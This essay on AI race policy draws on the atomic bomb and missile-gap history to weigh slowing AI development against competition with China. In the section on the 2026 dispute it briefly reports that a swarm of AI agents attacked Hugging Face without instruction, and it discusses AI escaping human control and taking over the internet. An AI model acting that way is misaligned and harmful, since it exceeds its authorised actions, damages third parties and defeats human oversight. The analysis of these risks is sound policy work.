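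The German threat turned out to be much smaller than Conant feared. By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, gave up on building one that autumn. Speer recalled in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star.

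In November 1944, American investigators learned from German scientists' papers captured in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Allied bomb project soon afterwards because its original purpose had been to counter a German bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

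The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1942, given what the Americans knew. By 1945 the project needed a different justification, which was ending the war with Japan. This change didn't affect the decision to risk igniting the atmosphere, because the physicists already considered ignition practically impossible. If they had put the risk at one in 1,000, someone would have had to reconsider whether the test was worth it without a German bomb to forestall.

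Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not depend on who built it or how carefully they worked, so hurrying to beat a rival in 1942 could not make ignition more likely. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the odds. If he is right, hurrying in response to a rival's threat can make an AI system more dangerous.

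### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A US intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviets could have 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. By 1960 the estimates were lower, but US intelligence agencies disagreed widely.

| Who made the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1961 |
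|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Usual figure today | About 4 |

The September 1961 estimate drew on photographs from the first American spy satellites. By then the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, more than the Soviet Union had.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Within weeks of his taking office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. The administration still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967, McNamara said that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

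The American buildup was a response to an exaggerated Soviet threat, and it also affected the Soviets. By late 1961 they knew the Americans had learned how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. Many historians think this was one reason the Soviets put shorter-range missiles in Cuba the next year, which created a real threat to the United States.

### The dispute of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

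The essay also limits how far democracies should slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes that limit as the size of American companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

When a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead, "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he blamed the warnings about AI on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On this view, competition with China doesn't have to justify a large gamble, because Trump doesn't think AI development is one. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, came closer to weighing the danger of AI against the danger of falling behind China. He wanted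 "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but without losing the American edge.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Martin also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented.

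Other critics doubted that Amodei should have such influence over the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

Chinese officials and analysts objected mainly to the part about China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Chen (2026) reports in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued Washington was sidelining safety by focusing on containing China. Xin also warned against using AI governance to lock in an existing lead.

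Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) calls the appeal a bid for market dominance. It argues that a company that believed in slowing down would do so itself, and that Anthropic had not. Anthropic partly answered that objection in November, when it delayed training its next model. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so its experts' views are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in private. Their complaint about a permanent lead is still worth taking seriously, because any agreement needs China's consent.

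Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington later in September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control, but *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs.

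An incident channel between two governments could stop one from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit how fast either side builds AI.

On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

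In his second essay, at the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to pace development. He calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable freeze that included China. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

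### How much caution can a lead buy?

Trump wants the United States to keep all of its lead in AI, but Amodei wants it to give up some of that lead by slowing development to work on safety.

If the United States were nine months ahead of China and both countries normally advanced at the same pace, it could stop for nine months or work at half speed for 18 before China caught up. Either choice would delay every later level of US capability by nine months, the full length of the lead.

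The table shows how much delay a nine-month lead allows over two years. That amount changes if China moves at a different pace or if its progress depends on American progress.

| China's progress | Delay before China catches up |
|---|---|
| 80% of the normal American pace | 13.8 months |
| The same pace | 9 months |
| 120% of the normal American pace | 4.2 months |
| Same pace, but half of it comes from following American models | 18 months |

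Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A nine-month lead isn't long enough for that if China keeps up the normal American pace by itself, and using all of it would leave no margin for error. His plan therefore also needs either an agreement with China or measures to slow China down. In the second essay he asks for the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills to restrain China. Mowshowitz supports them and agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

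The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on what one measures. The news site The Decoder reports an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have 4% of the computing capacity of its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If computing power tripled every year and nothing else mattered, a 25-fold gap would amount to a lead of almost three years. Yet Chinese labs remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Its policy paper on the year 2028 urges democracies not to squander their lead in computing power.

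Bauschard asks what kind of lead matters, since one country might have the best model while its rival has more robots, factories and engineers. A better model matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. A government that claims it can't risk slowing down should therefore say which ability it expects to lose and how soon.

Slowing down also might not shorten the lead. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, argues that Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models. Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, but the argument is plausible, since each new American model gives its rivals something better to copy. The last row of the table shows how valuable this effect would be if half of China's progress came from distillation.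 However, nobody has tested the argument, and a lab with nothing new to copy could put more effort into its own research.

Continuing at full speed could provoke the kind of pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like a "closing window". Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Smith thinks in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that China must first come to fear AI itself. There are some signs of that fear. According to Hyams, the head of China's Ministry of State Security argued in September that AI threatens party rule and called for tighter control.

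### A rival's accident and a rival's victory

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead in AI. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He adds that even if they avoid those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

China could not use an AI for conquest after losing control of it. Suppose that China has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first, and loses control in a third of those cases. The world then faces a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and a 20% chance of Chinese domination. If the technology is harder to control and China fails in two thirds of cases, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20% and the chance of domination falls to 10%. Bauschard complains that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that it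 will obey China. This is partly unfair, because Amodei's passage covers both cases, but evidence that AI will escape control does weaken the case for fearing Chinese domination.

The right policy also depends on whether the United States fears an accident or domination. Sharing the best American safety techniques with China would make an accident less likely, unless they led China to deploy a dangerous system sooner, but it might also help China build a weapon it can rely on.

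An accident that kills everyone is equally bad whoever causes it, but foreign domination is a political loss, and the government must decide how bad it would be compared with extinction, as with enmity in the race models. Suppose slowing down raises the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If domination is a tenth as bad as extinction, avoiding that increase justifies at most two extra percentage points of extinction risk. If it is a hundredth as bad, the limit is 0.2 points. Domination would have to be at least half as bad as extinction to justify ten points.

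Compton's supposed limit of three in a million implies a very different valuation. If the American bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by 20 percentage points, refusing any higher risk of human extinction would mean treating extinction as about 67,000 times worse than a Nazi victory. Few people who lived under Nazi rule would have thought the difference so large, but someone who counts all future generations might.

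How bad foreign domination would be depends largely on how long it would last. Most past empires eventually fell, but a tyranny that AI made permanent could count as an existential catastrophe. An official who considers a Chinese victory nearly as bad as extinction therefore needs evidence that it would be irreversible, not just evidence that China is making progress in AI.

### Why threat estimates run high

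Soviet secrecy let Americans believe in a missile gap. American spy planes photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. When analysts found no missile sites, they couldn't tell whether the Soviets had none or had hidden them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A weak rival has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and so may a company raising money.

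Planners then tend to prepare for the worst. McNamara said in 1967 that a strategic planner must prepare for the "worst plausible case", not only the most probable one. That is sensible for a single judgment, but the exaggeration multiplies when several cautious estimates are combined. If one analyst overestimates the number of factories by half, a second does the same for output per factory, and a third for the share of missiles deployed, the final estimate is about 3.4 times as high as it should be. The 1958 figure of 500 missiles also described what the Soviets could build if they chose to, which is easy to misread as a forecast.

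Institutions also benefit from some estimates more than others. In 1960, the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest estimate, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Hyams observes that the most vocal advocates of speeding up AI in 2026 have financial ties to its growth. Anthropic has an interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia has an interest in selling them chips. Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the two companies' chief executives have been on opposite sides over China all year. A leader who expects to lose office if a rival pulls ahead may also "gamble for resurrection", which means taking a large risk for a chance to stay in power.

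A government's interest in an estimate doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but its other choices can show how far it believes its own warnings. Hyams notes that the Trump administration reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China while warning against losing the race. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But if the chips raised China's pace from 80% to 100% of the normal American pace, the United States, starting with a nine-month lead, could delay 4.8 months less over two years without losing its lead. If a government accepts that loss for the sake of trade, its claim that it has no time to delay for safety is hard to believe.

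Worst-case estimates are most harmful when officials use them for only one of the two dangers. Suppose a government's best guess is that hurrying AI development adds three percentage points to the risk of extinction, while slowing down adds ten points to the risk of domination by a foreign rival, which it considers a fifth as bad. Slowing down is then the better choice, because ten points of domination risk are as bad as two points of extinction risk. If the government uses a worst case of 20 points for domination, that is as bad as four points of extinction risk, and hurrying looks better. But if it also uses a worst case of nine points for extinction from AI, slowing down is better again.

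### The danger of underestimating a rival

Governments have also underestimated real threats. In 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place in August 1949. After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers went from too high to too low. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that the Pentagon had repeatedly underestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets would deploy during the 1960s.

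A government that has underestimated a threat can overcorrect and later overestimate it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear program was far more advanced than Western governments had realized. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding the program, but after the 2003 invasion investigators found that it had not been doing so.

Secret cheating is the most relevant danger for an agreement on AI. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its program. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Given this history, Amodei's insistence on a verifiable freeze is reasonable, because a country that stopped on trust might discover years later that its rival had continued.

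Governments can overestimate a rival or underestimate it, so neither assuming the worst nor dismissing the threat works as a general rule. Better information helps prevent both mistakes. Satellite photographs largely settled the dispute over the missile gap in about a year, and they cost far less than 1,000 missiles. AI is harder to observe, because a photograph of a data center doesn't show what its computers are training. Inspectors in the laboratories could find out, but each government would have to admit people its rival trusts.
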